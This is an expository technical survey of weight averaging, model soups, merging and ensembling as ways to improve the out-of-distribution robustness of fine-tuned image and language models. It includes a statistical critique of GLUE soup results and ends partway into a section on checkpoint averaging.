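# Weight averaging and ensembling for out-of-distribution robustness of fine-tuned language models

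## How models are averaged, merged and ensembled, and what counts as a shift

Weight averaging and ensembling both combine several trained neural networks into one predictor. Weight averaging takes the average of the networks' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and produces a single network of the original size. Ensembling keeps every network, runs them all on each input and averages their outputs. Both can raise accuracy on data from the same source as the training data (in-distribution data). Researchers also use them to reduce the accuracy that fine-tuned models tend to lose on data from a different source (out-of-distribution, or OOD, data). Averaging is among the most dependable ways to reduce this loss in image classification. With language models, the outcome depends much more on what researchers average and how the test text differs from the training text.

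### Pre-training, fine-tuning and validation

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict hidden or following words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training from the pre-trained weights on a smaller dataset with a narrower purpose, such as sentence pairs labelled by human annotators. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) write this step as θ = FineTune(θ₀, h), where θ₀ is the pre-trained weights and h is the hyperparameters, the settings of the run, including the learning rate, the number of training steps and the random seed that fixes the order of the data.

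A pre-trained encoder such as BERT turns a text into a vector of numbers but has no outputs for the labels of a new task. Researchers therefore attach a small layer, the classification head, which converts the vector into one score (a logit) per label. The head's weights start at random values, so two runs from the same pre-trained weights can differ in that layer before fine-tuning starts. Models that generate text can write the label as a word and need no new head.

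Researchers choose among training runs by comparing the resulting models on a validation set of labelled examples held out from training. A separate test set gives the final score. The validation set normally comes from the same source as the training data, so choosing this way favours in-distribution accuracy without measuring performance on other distributions.

### The methods and what they cost

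In the formulas below, f(x, θ) is the output of a network with weights θ for input x. All models in a combination have the same architecture.

| Method | Ingredients | Formula | Training cost | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | k models | (1/k) Σ f(x, θᵢ) | k runs | k models |
| Checkpoint average | k saved points of one run | f(x, (1/k) Σ θᵢ) | one run | one model |
| Run average | k runs on one task | f(x, (1/k) Σ θᵢ) | k runs | one model |
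| Greedy soup | the m runs, out of k, that pass a validation check | f(x, (1/m) Σ θᵢ) | k runs, plus about k validation passes | one model |
| Base-to-fine-tuned interpolation | base θ₀ and one fine-tuned model θ₁ | f(x, (1−α)θ₀ + αθ₁) | one run | one model |
| Merge | k models from one base, usually for different tasks | f(x, θ₀ + λ Σ (θᵢ − θ₀)) | one run per task | one model |

An ensemble of twenty models needs twenty sets of weights in memory and twenty forward passes for every input. Some researchers average the models' probabilities and others their logits, as Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) note in *BUMP*. The remaining methods all produce a single ordinary network. Checkpoint averaging needs the least training, since all the checkpoints come from one run. Run averaging needs k trained models, but anyone who searches over hyperparameters has already trained them and would otherwise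 discard all but one.

Wortsman and colleagues build a greedy soup to leave out models that would make the average less accurate. They sort the models by validation accuracy, start with the best one, and try adding each of the others in turn. They keep a model if the average's validation accuracy does not fall. This guarantees that the soup is at least as accurate as the best single model on the validation set, but not on other data.

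Interpolation towards the base model has a different rationale. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), which applied it to image classifiers under the name WiSE-FT, observes that the base model does well under shift while the fine-tuned model does well on the data it was tuned for. The coefficient α sets the balance between the two. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses the same formula on two small text generators, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. The method needs a base model that can already attempt the task, which rules out BERT with a random head but usually not a text generator.

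In a merge, the difference θᵢ − θ₀ is the task vector of model i, and λ scales the sum of these vectors. With λ = 1/k, the merge is the average of the k models. Two common variants, TIES and DARE, edit the task vectors before adding them. TIES drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts between models, while DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest. Merging requires no new training when the fine-tuned models already exist, as thousands do in public repositories.

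### Why averaging weights can fail

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the average of two good sets of weights need not be a good set of weights. Two hidden units are enough to show it. Take

f(x) = a₁·relu(w₁·x) + a₂·relu(w₂·x),

where relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Model A has w = (1, −1) and a = (1, −1). It computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which is x for every input. Model B has the same units in the opposite order, w = (−1, 1) and a = (−1, 1), and also computes x. An ensemble of A and B returns x. The average of their weights is w = (0, 0) and a = (0, 0), and that network returns 0 whatever the input.

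A network with a share λ of B's weights and 1−λ of A's computes (1−2λ)²·x. Its output falls to 0.64x at λ = 0.1, 0.25x at λ = 0.25 and 0 at the midpoint, then returns to x as the weights approach B.

Swapping any two hidden units in a layer of a neural network, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10^3498 such rearrangements for a network with three layers of 512 units. Nothing makes two networks that start from different random weights end up with the same arrangement.

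Fine-tuning from a common base mostly avoids the problem. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that pre-training has already given each hidden unit a role, and fine-tuning tends to preserve it, so the same units still correspond across models. The models' weights also stay close together. Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is nearly linear, and for an exactly linear function, the output of the averaged weights equals the average of the outputs.

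Wortsman and colleagues worked out what remains when the function is only nearly linear. For two models mixed in proportion α,

loss of the weight average − loss of the ensemble ≈ ½·α(1−α)·(−C + β²V).

C is the curvature of the weight average's loss along the line between the two models. V is the variance across labels of the difference between the two models' logits, weighted by the averaged model's predicted probabilities and averaged over inputs. β is a constant that adjusts the confidence of the predictions. If the loss curves upward, C is positive, which favours the weight average. V is never negative, so it can only favour the ensemble, but it shrinks when the models nearly agree or when the averaged model is confident. Among fine-tuned image models, the approximation tracked the measured differences well once the researchers excluded the highest learning rate, at which fine-tuning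 had moved the weights far from the base model.

### Loss barriers and linear connectivity

The usual test of whether two models can share an average is the loss barrier. With L(θ) for the loss, it is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of { L((1−λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1−λ)·L(θ_A) + λ·L(θ_B)] }.

The barrier between models A and B is the largest amount by which the loss at any point on the straight line between their weights exceeds the linear interpolation of their two losses at that point. Two models are linearly connected if the barrier between them is near zero. For the swapped units above, with squared error and inputs whose mean square is 1, the barrier is 1, which equals the loss of a network that always outputs 0.

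Published barriers are not always comparable because they use different definitions. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) use the formula above. Ainsworth and colleagues subtract the mean of the two endpoint losses and restrict the definition to endpoints of about equal loss, while Song and Zheng subtract the larger loss. These definitions agree when the endpoints are equally good but differ when one is much worse, as a base model often is compared with its fine-tuned version. For example, a loss that climbs steadily from 0.2 to 1.0 has a barrier of 0 under the formula above and 0.4 if one subtracts the mean.

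Much of the confidence in shared starting points comes from *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020), which found no loss barrier between image networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, but clear barriers between networks trained from scratch, even from identical random weights. The runs therefore need to share some training, not just their initial weights. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models, whose fine-tuned versions share nearly all of their training history, and adds that very large networks seem to have more room for straight low-loss paths between models.

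Language models without the shared history fail the test badly. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, interpolated between independently pre-trained open Pythia models and measured barriers of 9.89 at 14 million parameters and 4.60 at one billion. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, 4.60 means that the mixed model gives the correct next token about a hundredth of the probability the originals do. Matching up the parts of the two models by the similarity of their weights did not help at the larger size (4.75). The barrier fell to 0.23 only when they trained the alignment to lower the loss along the line between the models, using rotations of the networks' internal vectors as well as reorderings of their parts.

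Models fine-tuned from the same starting point are likely, but not guaranteed, to be linearly connected. Juneja and colleagues found loss barriers between BERT classifiers that differed only in their random seed. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that long fine-tuning also makes merged models worse in both vision and language, and attributes this to a few difficult examples that the separate models memorise late in training.

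Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained adapters, small sets of added weights, for Qwen 3.5 models of 0.8 to 4 billion parameters on five domains such as mathematics and code. The barrier between adapters rose with training time but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the number of steps that minimised validation loss. By then, plain averages of the adapters had lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy, so a moderate barrier is evidently a poor guide to the average's accuracy. TIES merges of the same adapters did best with training past the validation optimum, so the longer-trained adapters still contained something useful that plain averaging failed to keep.

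### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Beyond that, the shifts that language researchers study have little in common.

When the text source changes, the task and the labels stay the same. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews might be tested on reviews of kitchen appliances, or a question-answering model trained on Wikipedia might be tested on news. Vocabulary, length and style change, and sometimes the annotators' habits do too. In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, the language changes. Researchers fine-tune a multilingual model on labelled English examples and test it in another language, such as Swahili, without using any labelled Swahili, so the model's knowledge of Swahili has to come from pre-training.

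Some challenge sets keep the language and genre the same but break a shortcut that a model may rely on. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat", though both share their main words with the original. A model that only counts shared words accepts both. The HANS dataset contains sentence pairs on which such shortcuts fail, and PAWS-QQP rearranges the words of questions to test paraphrase detection in a similar way.

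Held-out tasks are a larger shift, because none of the component models was fine-tuned on them. For example, a merge of a summarisation model and a translation model might have to answer questions about a table. No in-distribution score exists for such a task, so researchers have to compare the merge with the base model, or with a single model trained on all the other tasks together.

For reward models, the shift comes from using them to train other models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores a language model's answers. Developers train another language model, the policy, to produce answers that score highly. As this training proceeds, the policy's answers become less like those in the reward model's training data. The training also favours answers that the reward model overrates, so errors too rare to matter in a random sample can come to dominate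 the policy's answers.

A gain on in-distribution data is not evidence of robustness to any of these shifts. Suppose word overlap gives the right label for 95% of in-distribution sentence pairs, and several models rely on overlap alone but deviate from it at random about 1% of the time. Each scores about 94%. On a challenge set where overlap always misleads, each scores about 1% because of its random deviations. An average of the models that removes this noise scores 95% in distribution and 0% on the challenge set. A model that reads the sentences properly, with ordinary mistakes, might score 92% on both, but it would rank last on a validation set from the training source.

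A model that is better overall will usually score higher on shifted data too, so some researchers look for effective robustness, which is OOD performance beyond what in-distribution performance predicts. The data used to pick a mixing coefficient can also affect the measured gain, because tuning on the shifted test set uses information that would not be available for an unseen domain. This choice can reverse the sign of a small effect. When Kiss and colleagues interpolated between image networks with unmatched units, a coefficient fixed beforehand on training data lowered test accuracy by 0.073 percentage points on average, while the best coefficient for each pair on the test set raised it by 0.056.

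## What averaging achieved for image classifiers

Much of the evidence that averaging helps under shift comes from models fine-tuned on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers test these models on ImageNet itself and on five other test sets that share some or all of its categories: ImageNet-V2 (new photographs collected to reproduce the original test set), ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions), ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) and ImageNet-A (photographs that an older network misclassified). They usually report the mean accuracy over these five as the score under shift.

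The base model is usually CLIP, which is pre-trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP can classify images before any fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares the image with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and returns the category whose caption fits best.

### Averaging many fine-tuning runs

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet 72 times. They chose the learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs, label smoothing and data augmentation at random for each run, and held out about 2% of the training images for validation.

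| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Uniform soup (all 72 models) | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup (5 models) | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The greedy soup beats the best single model by 0.65 points on ImageNet and by 2.92 points under distribution shift. The uniform soup, which averages all the models, is 0.41 points worse than the best single model on ImageNet but 3.62 points better under shift, so anyone choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have rejected it. Compared with uniform averaging, greedy selection raises the soup's accuracy by about a point on ImageNet and lowers it by 0.7 points under shift. For ensembles, greedy selection similarly raises accuracy by 0.71 points on ImageNet and lowers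 it by 1.33 points under shift.

The two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet but by 4 points under shift, and that 4-point difference is larger than the greedy soup's gain. The size of the gain therefore depends partly on which model happened to come first on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues ran a stricter comparison with ViT-G, a much larger model that they fine-tuned 58 times. They compared a greedy soup of 14 models with the single model that had the best mean over the shifted sets, a choice that requires the test labels. The soup still scored higher, 85.02 to 84.68. It beat the model that validation would have picked by 0.64 points under shift and 0.22 on ImageNet, so the gain is real but much smaller than for ViT-B/32.

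An ensemble of 20 models that differed only in random seed was better calibrated than its members, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but a soup of the same models was not. Soups also produced smaller gains on ImageNet when the model was pre-trained on a narrower set of images, and the gains for text classifiers were smaller still.

### Interpolating between CLIP and its fine-tuned version

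In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuning a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its mean accuracy on the shifted sets from 73.4% to 68.6%. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights equally produced a model that scored 86.8% and 76.9%, better than either model on both measures. The pattern was clearest on ImageNet-A, where fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 65.4% and the averaged model scored 79.9%.

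Nearly all of this improvement is effective robustness. The mix and the fine-tuned model are 8.3 points apart under shift but within a point of each other on ImageNet, so in-distribution accuracy can't explain the gain. Tuning on test data explains little of it, since choosing the best mixing coefficient for each measure raised the scores by only 0.3 and 0.5 points.

On six further shifts, including satellite images, wildlife cameras and video frames, the equal mix beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points and never lost more than 0.3 points in distribution. Zero-shot CLIP scored under 30% on the satellite and wildlife shifts, but mixing it in still added 3.5 and 6.2 points, so the base model does not have to be good at the task for averaging to help.

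In the same experiments, validation accuracy was again a poor predictor of accuracy on shifted data. Two models trained with learning rates a factor of ten apart differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data.

### Unseen domains on DomainBed

The ImageNet studies train models on one source and test them on several others. DomainBed, a domain generalization benchmark, uses several domains for training and holds one out for testing. It has five datasets, each split into domains such as photographs, clip art and paintings, and each domain is held out in turn. Researchers all use the same code and network, a ResNet50, and choose models using validation data from the training domains.

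*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) reports a mean accuracy of 63.3% for plain training and 64.6% for Coral, the best of the methods for learning features that stay the same across domains. SWAD, which averages checkpoints from a single run and uses validation data to avoid overfitted ones, reaches 66.9%. The paper's own method, DiWA, averages weights from separate runs and reaches 68.0%.

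The DiWA figure comes from 60 runs that all start from the same pre-trained network and the same classification head, which the researchers trained first while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Averaging accounts for only part of the 4.7-point difference from plain training. In the researchers' own runs with that head, the best single model scored 65.6%, 2.4 points below the 60-run average. Averaging checkpoints within one run gave 67.1%, or 1.5 of those 2.4 points. An average of 20 runs gave 67.6%, slightly more than the 67.2% of an ensemble of 20. The gain from averaging also varied by dataset, from half a point on VLCS to 3.4 points on OfficeHome and DomainNet.

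### Which errors an average can remove

Ramé and colleagues explain these gains by splitting the expected error of an averaged model into four parts. Suppose that one draws M training runs from the same recipe, with varying seeds and hyperparameters. For squared error on the test domain,

expected error = E[ bias² + (1/M)·var + ((M−1)/M)·cov ] + O(Δ²).

- The bias is the difference between the correct answer and the mean prediction over all the runs that the recipe could produce.
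- The variance is how much a single run's prediction scatters around that mean.
- The covariance is how far two runs scatter in the same direction on the same input.
- Δ is the largest distance between any one model's weights and the average weights. Ramé and colleagues call this the locality term.

The first three terms are the standard result for ensembles. The locality term appears because a weight average only approximates an ensemble, with an error that grows as the square of the distance between the models. A single model has an error of bias² + var, so when Δ is small, averaging reduces the error by ((M−1)/M)·(var − cov) without changing the bias.

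If bias² is 4, the variance 2 and the covariance 1, a single model's error is 6 and the average of 20 models has an error of 5.05. If a shift triples the variance and covariance, the single model's error rises to 10 and the average's to 7.15. If a shift doubles bias² instead, the single model's error is again 10, but the average's is 9.05. Averaging therefore reduces error three times as much under the first shift as under the second, even though a single model's error is the same under both.

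Ramé and colleagues connect these two cases to two types of shift. Under *diversity shift*, the inputs change but their relationship to the labels does not. In a simplified model of a very wide network, they derive that variance grows as test inputs move away from the training inputs, because the training data constrains predictions less there. Under *correlation shift*, the relationship between inputs and labels changes, which raises the bias. Averaging failed on their example of this, ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits in which colour predicts the label during training but the relationship reverses at test time. The DomainBed datasets mostly involve diversity shift, on which averaging does well.

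For text, the theory predicts that averaging should help when only the source changes, such as from film reviews to appliance reviews, and do little on challenge sets where a shortcut learned in training stops working. The formula does not cover interpolation between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because the two do not come from separate runs of the same training procedure.

Covariance and locality also pull against each other. Runs that differ more make fewer of the same mistakes, but their weights are further apart. Ramé and colleagues show the conflict on one domain of OfficeHome, with 20 models in each combination:

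| How the runs differ | Weight average (%) | Ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting head, moderate hyperparameters | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different starting heads, moderate hyperparameters | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Same starting head, extreme hyperparameters | 56.6 | 64.3 |

Starting the runs from different heads made the ensemble better but the weight average worse. This matters for encoders such as BERT, whose runs usually start from different random heads.

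Flatness is a rival explanation for the gains from averaging, and it may contribute, but it cannot be the main reason. The idea is that averaging lands in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights matter little, and that flat solutions generalise better. Ramé and colleagues object that the mathematical bound behind this view has separate terms for flatness and distribution shift, so extra flatness should help just as much without any shift. They also compare averaging with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for flat regions directly. SAM found solutions about as flat as averaging did, but scored 64.5% on DomainBed, compared with 66.9% for averaging with SWAD. Using both together gave 65.5%.

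### When a weight average beats an ensemble

The decomposition treats a weight average as an imperfect ensemble, so it cannot explain why the average sometimes does better. The approximation by Wortsman and colleagues from the previous section can explain this. For an equal mix of two models, it gives the difference between the weight average's loss and the ensemble's as about (β²V − C)/8, where C is the curvature of the loss along the line between the models and V is their disagreement. If the logits changed exactly linearly along that line, C would equal β²V and the two methods would have the same loss. The weight average does better when the loss curves upward more steeply than it would with linear logits, because this puts the loss at the midpoint further below the mean of the two models' losses.

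Ensembles of neural networks usually beat their members, so a soup of text models whose loss is close to the ensemble's should also beat the individual models. But where a loss barrier lies between the models, the loss typically bulges upward in the middle, so C is negative there and both terms favour the ensemble. Fine-tuned text models with barriers between them should therefore gain more from ensembling than from weight averaging.

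Among pairs of the CLIP models, ensembles tended to be slightly better on ImageNet and soups slightly better under shift. ViT-G gave a similar result, with the greedy ensemble matching the greedy soup on ImageNet (90.93% and 90.94%) but scoring 0.69 points lower under shift. The approximation is consistent with this pattern but does not predict it. Lower confidence on unfamiliar images would increase V, which favours the ensemble, so the soup can do better under shift only if the curvature increases by more.

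### Correct averages of two wrong models

An averaged model can also correctly classify an input that both of its component models get wrong. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) found many such images when averaging zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, there were more of these images than the average's net gain over the better of the two models, so the average also misclassified some images that the better model got right.

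One example has three classes: dog, cow and camel. In the training photographs, dogs are black and indoors, cows have dotted coats and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and its fur. Both are tested on a photograph of a brown dog on grass. The first gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and the second gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Each picks the wrong animal, but averaging their scores gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which correctly ranks dog first. Averaging works here because the dog's shape supports the right answer in both models, while the grass misleads only the first and the brown fur misleads only the second.

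Lin and colleagues then analyse a simplified classifier in which every feature has one vote. Two models each use two reliable features and three shortcuts, with no feature in common. Under shift, each shortcut has a probability p of pointing to one of the three classes at random. A single model's reliable features are outvoted by a particular wrong class when all three shortcuts point to it, which has probability (p/3)³, or 2.7% at p = 0.9. The averaged model has four reliable features and six shortcuts, so that class could overturn the correct answer only if at least five shortcuts point to it, which has a probability of about 1.1%.

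This is compatible with the claim that averaging cannot help when correlations change, because shortcuts can cause two kinds of error. Errors from shortcuts that differ between runs are part of the variance, which averaging reduces, while errors from a shortcut that every run shares are bias, which averaging does not reduce. Lin and colleagues tested both cases with coloured digits. With 32 colour patches as possible shortcuts, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% under a moderate shift and their ensemble scored 78.6%. Under the strongest shift, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6% and the ensemble scored 29.3%, a smaller gain. With a single patch, both networks learned the same shortcut and the ensemble gained little.

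Their analysis also shows how weight averages differ from ensembles. In their two-layer model, a feature that both networks use counts four times as much in the weight average as a feature that only one uses, because averaging doubles its relative weight in each layer. In an ensemble, it counts only twice as much. Weight averaging therefore has an advantage if the shared features are the reliable ones. If the networks share a shortcut instead, weight averaging may amplify it more than ensembling does, which is a particular concern for text datasets in which one shortcut predicts most of the labels.

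An overconfident model can also make the average worse, because its large logits outweigh the other model's. Fine-tuned CLIP classified 37% of ImageNet-A images correctly, but its average confidence was above 70%. Lin and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by fine-tuning with softened labels and blends of pairs of images, and the interpolated model's mean accuracy over the five shifted sets rose from 63.0% to 64.9%. The fine-tuned model also improved on its own, from 53.8% to 56.6%, so better calibration may not be the only reason for the gain. However, scaling down the weights of the ordinary fine-tuned model before averaging gave nearly the same benefit.

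### Merging models from different domains

In the studies above, every fine-tuning run used data from the same sources. Chaves, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging*, fine-tuned a separate CLIP model on each domain, merged all but one of the models and tested the result on the domain left out. They used eight datasets, two of them medical, with 49 domains in total. They used no data for tuning, so they fixed the scaling factor λ at 1 for every merging rule.

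| Method | What it does with the task vectors | ViT-B/32 (%) | ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | (no merging) | 55.63 | 64.53 |
| Task arithmetic | adds them | 42.47 | 53.89 |
| Iso-CTS | as Iso-C, with extra directions specific to each model | 60.43 | 69.21 |
| Iso-C | gives the main directions of the summed change equal strength | 61.31 | 69.78 |
| MagMax | keeps the largest change to each weight | 61.53 | 71.60 |
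| PCB | rescales each change by how the models compete over it | 63.38 | 71.40 |
| Ensemble | (averages the models' logits) | 64.57 | 71.81 |
| TIES | drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts | 64.84 | 72.46 |
| TSV | makes the models' main directions orthogonal | 64.95 | 72.14 |
| SCORE | finds shared directions and removes outlying interactions | 65.69 | 73.04 |

Every merging rule except task arithmetic beat the zero-shot model on average. TIES, TSV and SCORE (the rule Chaves and colleagues propose) also beat the ensemble at both sizes. This supports the older ImageNet finding that one combined network can match several separate ones under distribution shift.

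The averages hide large differences between datasets. For ViT-B/32, more than three-quarters of SCORE's total gain over zero-shot CLIP comes from the two medical datasets and a set of wildlife-camera images. Zero-shot CLIP scored below 25% on all three. On DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP already scored 56.1%, TIES, TSV, MagMax and Iso-C all scored lower.

Task arithmetic reached only 5.4% accuracy on DomainNet, probably because of its scale. With λ = 1, it adds all five task vectors at full strength. If they point in similar directions, the merged model ends up about five times as far from the base as their average would be. On a dataset of retina scans with only three source models, task arithmetic gave the best result of any rule for ViT-L/14. Chaves and colleagues did not test the plain average (λ = 1/k), so their results do not show that the more elaborate rules are necessary. They also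 did not test a model trained on all the source domains together, which would be the obvious choice for anyone who has the data.

The researchers found that the task vectors of six DomainNet models shared more of their main directions than those of models fine-tuned for eight different tasks. They argue that models fine-tuned for the same task in different domains therefore interfere with each other more when merged. If this holds for text, merging sentiment classifiers from different types of review could be harder than merging a summariser with a translator.

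### Regularities to check in text

The image results suggest six things to look for in language models:

- Averaging gains more under shift than in distribution.
- Validation data from the training source is a poor guide to which model or combination will do best under shift.
- Weight averages match or beat ensembles under shift if the runs start from the same weights, including the head, and use similar settings. Otherwise, ensembles do better.
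- Mixing a fine-tuned model with its base recovers accuracy lost under shift, as long as the base can attempt the task.
- Averaging helps with unfamiliar inputs and with shortcuts that differ between runs, but not with a shortcut that every run has learned.
- Merging models from several domains usually improves on the base model in a new domain, but the result depends heavily on the merging rule and its scaling.

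## Averaging BERT and T5 classifiers on GLUE

The model soups paper includes a small text experiment alongside its image results. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and the text-to-text model T5 on four tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding.

| Task | What the model decides | Training examples | Validation examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same | 3,700 | 409 | mean of accuracy and F1 |
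| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 | 277 | accuracy |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,600 | 1,043 | Matthews correlation × 100 |
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive | 67,000 | 873 | accuracy |

The validation examples come from the same sources as the training examples, so the experiment measures in-distribution performance only.

The researchers fine-tuned each model 32 times on each task, choosing the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and seed at random. Each cell below gives the score of the best single model, then the uniform soup of all 32, then the greedy soup.

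| Model | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 88.3 / 76.0 / 88.3 | 61.0 / 52.7 / 61.7 | 59.1 / 0.0 / 59.1 | 92.5 / 89.9 / 93.0 |
| BERT-large | 88.8 / 15.8 / 88.8 | 56.7 / 52.7 / 56.7 | 63.1 / 1.9 / 63.1 | 92.2 / 50.8 / 92.3 |
| T5-small | 89.7 / 82.7 / 89.7 | 70.0 / 61.7 / 70.0 | 42.2 / 10.4 / 43.0 | 91.7 / 91.1 / 91.7 |
| T5-base | 91.8 / 86.4 / 92.4 | 78.3 / 71.8 / 79.1 | 58.8 / 12.3 / 60.2 | 94.6 / 94.6 / 94.7 |
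| T5-large | 93.4 / 74.8 / 93.4 | 82.7 / 50.2 / 84.8 | 61.7 / 0.0 / 62.7 | 96.3 / 96.0 / 96.3 |

The greedy soup beat the best single model in 10 of the 20 combinations and tied it in the other 10. Most of the gains were below one point. The paper's main table lists the T5-base gain on CoLA as +0.4, but it should be +1.4, since both the table and the appendix give the scores as 58.8 and 60.2.

No uniform soup beat the best single model. One tied with it on SST-2, to the nearest tenth of a point, and several did no better than guessing. On CoLA, the BERT-base and T5-large soups both had a Matthews correlation of 0, meaning their predictions were uncorrelated with the correct labels.

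### How large the gains are compared with the noise

RTE has 277 validation pairs, so each pair changes accuracy by 0.36 points. BERT-base's 0.7-point gain comes from classifying two more pairs correctly, 171 instead of 169. The standard error of 61% accuracy on 277 examples is √(0.61 × 0.39 / 277), or 2.9 points, which is about four times the gain.

This figure overstates the noise in the comparison, because both models answer the same pairs and a hard sample would lower both scores. The comparison depends only on the pairs that exactly one model gets right. A net gain of two needs at least two such pairs. If there are exactly two, and either model is equally likely to be the one that gets each pair right, the soup gets both a quarter of the time. With ten such pairs, the soup has a net gain of two or more 38% of the time. So a soup no better than the single model would often produce BERT-base's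 result on RTE.

The largest gain in the table, 2.1 points for T5-large on RTE, comes from six more correctly classified pairs. If the soup corrected six answers and introduced no errors, chance would produce that result 1.6% of the time. If it corrected eight and introduced two errors, chance would produce a gain at least as large 5.5% of the time. Either way, the evidence is weak because this gain is the largest of 20 comparisons. On SST-2, the 0.1-point gains of BERT-large and T5-base amount to about one sentence each.

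### Why soups seem to do less for text

The text gains were close to the image gains on in-distribution data, although Wortsman and colleagues describe them as less pronounced. The mean text gain over the 20 combinations is 0.4 points, while the greedy soups of CLIP and ViT-G gained 0.65 and 0.22 points on ImageNet. The larger image gains came under distribution shift, which the text experiment did not test. Half the greedy soups of text models gained nothing and the uniform soups often collapsed, and both results need explaining.

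Small validation sets are part of the explanation. The ImageNet experiments used roughly 25,000 held-out images to decide whether a model belonged in the soup. With RTE's 277 sentence pairs, the same check will often include a harmful model or leave out a useful one. But the gains do not follow the size of the validation set. They average 0.7 points on RTE, which has the smallest set, and 0.6 on CoLA, which has the largest. On MRPC and SST-2 they average 0.1, perhaps because the best single models already score around 90 or higher.

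Randomly initialized classification heads cannot be the cause, because the models in this experiment had none. T5 wrote its answer as text, and BERT filled in masked words after a list of options such as "A) acceptable". Every run therefore started from the same weights. Random heads could still be a problem in other text experiments, where researchers sometimes train a head first and then freeze it.

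Wortsman and colleagues suggest that the runs were too similar, and that varying the settings more, including data augmentation, might produce more diverse models and better soups. Among pairs of CLIP models, those whose weights had moved in more different directions gained more from averaging. The researchers did not test the idea on text, and the uniform soups point to a different problem. If the models were merely too similar, their average would perform about as well as they do, not at chance.

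The range of learning rates is a likelier cause of the poor uniform soups, and Wortsman and colleagues mention it as a possible one. They drew the rates evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, so about a third of the runs used a rate above 10⁻⁴. The search for CLIP stopped at 10⁻⁴, where image models were already hard to average. Suitable rates differ between models, so this comparison is only suggestive. Some runs also seem to have learned very little, since the best of 32 BERT-large models got only 11 more RTE pairs right than the collapsed uniform soup.

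The text results include no ensembles. An ensemble of the same models would have helped to separate these explanations. If it had also gained little, the runs were probably too similar or too poor. If it had gained a lot, the models had useful differences that averaging their weights destroyed, as one would expect from the loss barriers that Juneja and colleagues found between BERT classifiers.

The greedy soups may also have been built on the same examples used to report the scores. The paper describes a separate selection set for ImageNet but not for the text tasks. Selecting on the reported set would guarantee that no greedy soup scores below the best single model, and none in the table does. If the sets were the same, the true gains are probably smaller than the reported ones, so this overlap cannot explain why the reported gains are small.

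Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how large this kind of bias can be in newer models. They fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, and saved 10 to 31 checkpoints in each of 75 runs. They then split the test questions in half and chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on that half and by 0.05 points on the other. They selected single checkpoints, but a greedy soup also keeps whatever scores best on a limited set of examples.

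### Averaging checkpoints from one run

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) is a form of checkpoint averaging. The original 2018 recipe for image networks starts averaging after about 75% of training and adds one checkpoint per epoch. The learning rate is constant or cyclical during this phase so that the checkpoints differ.

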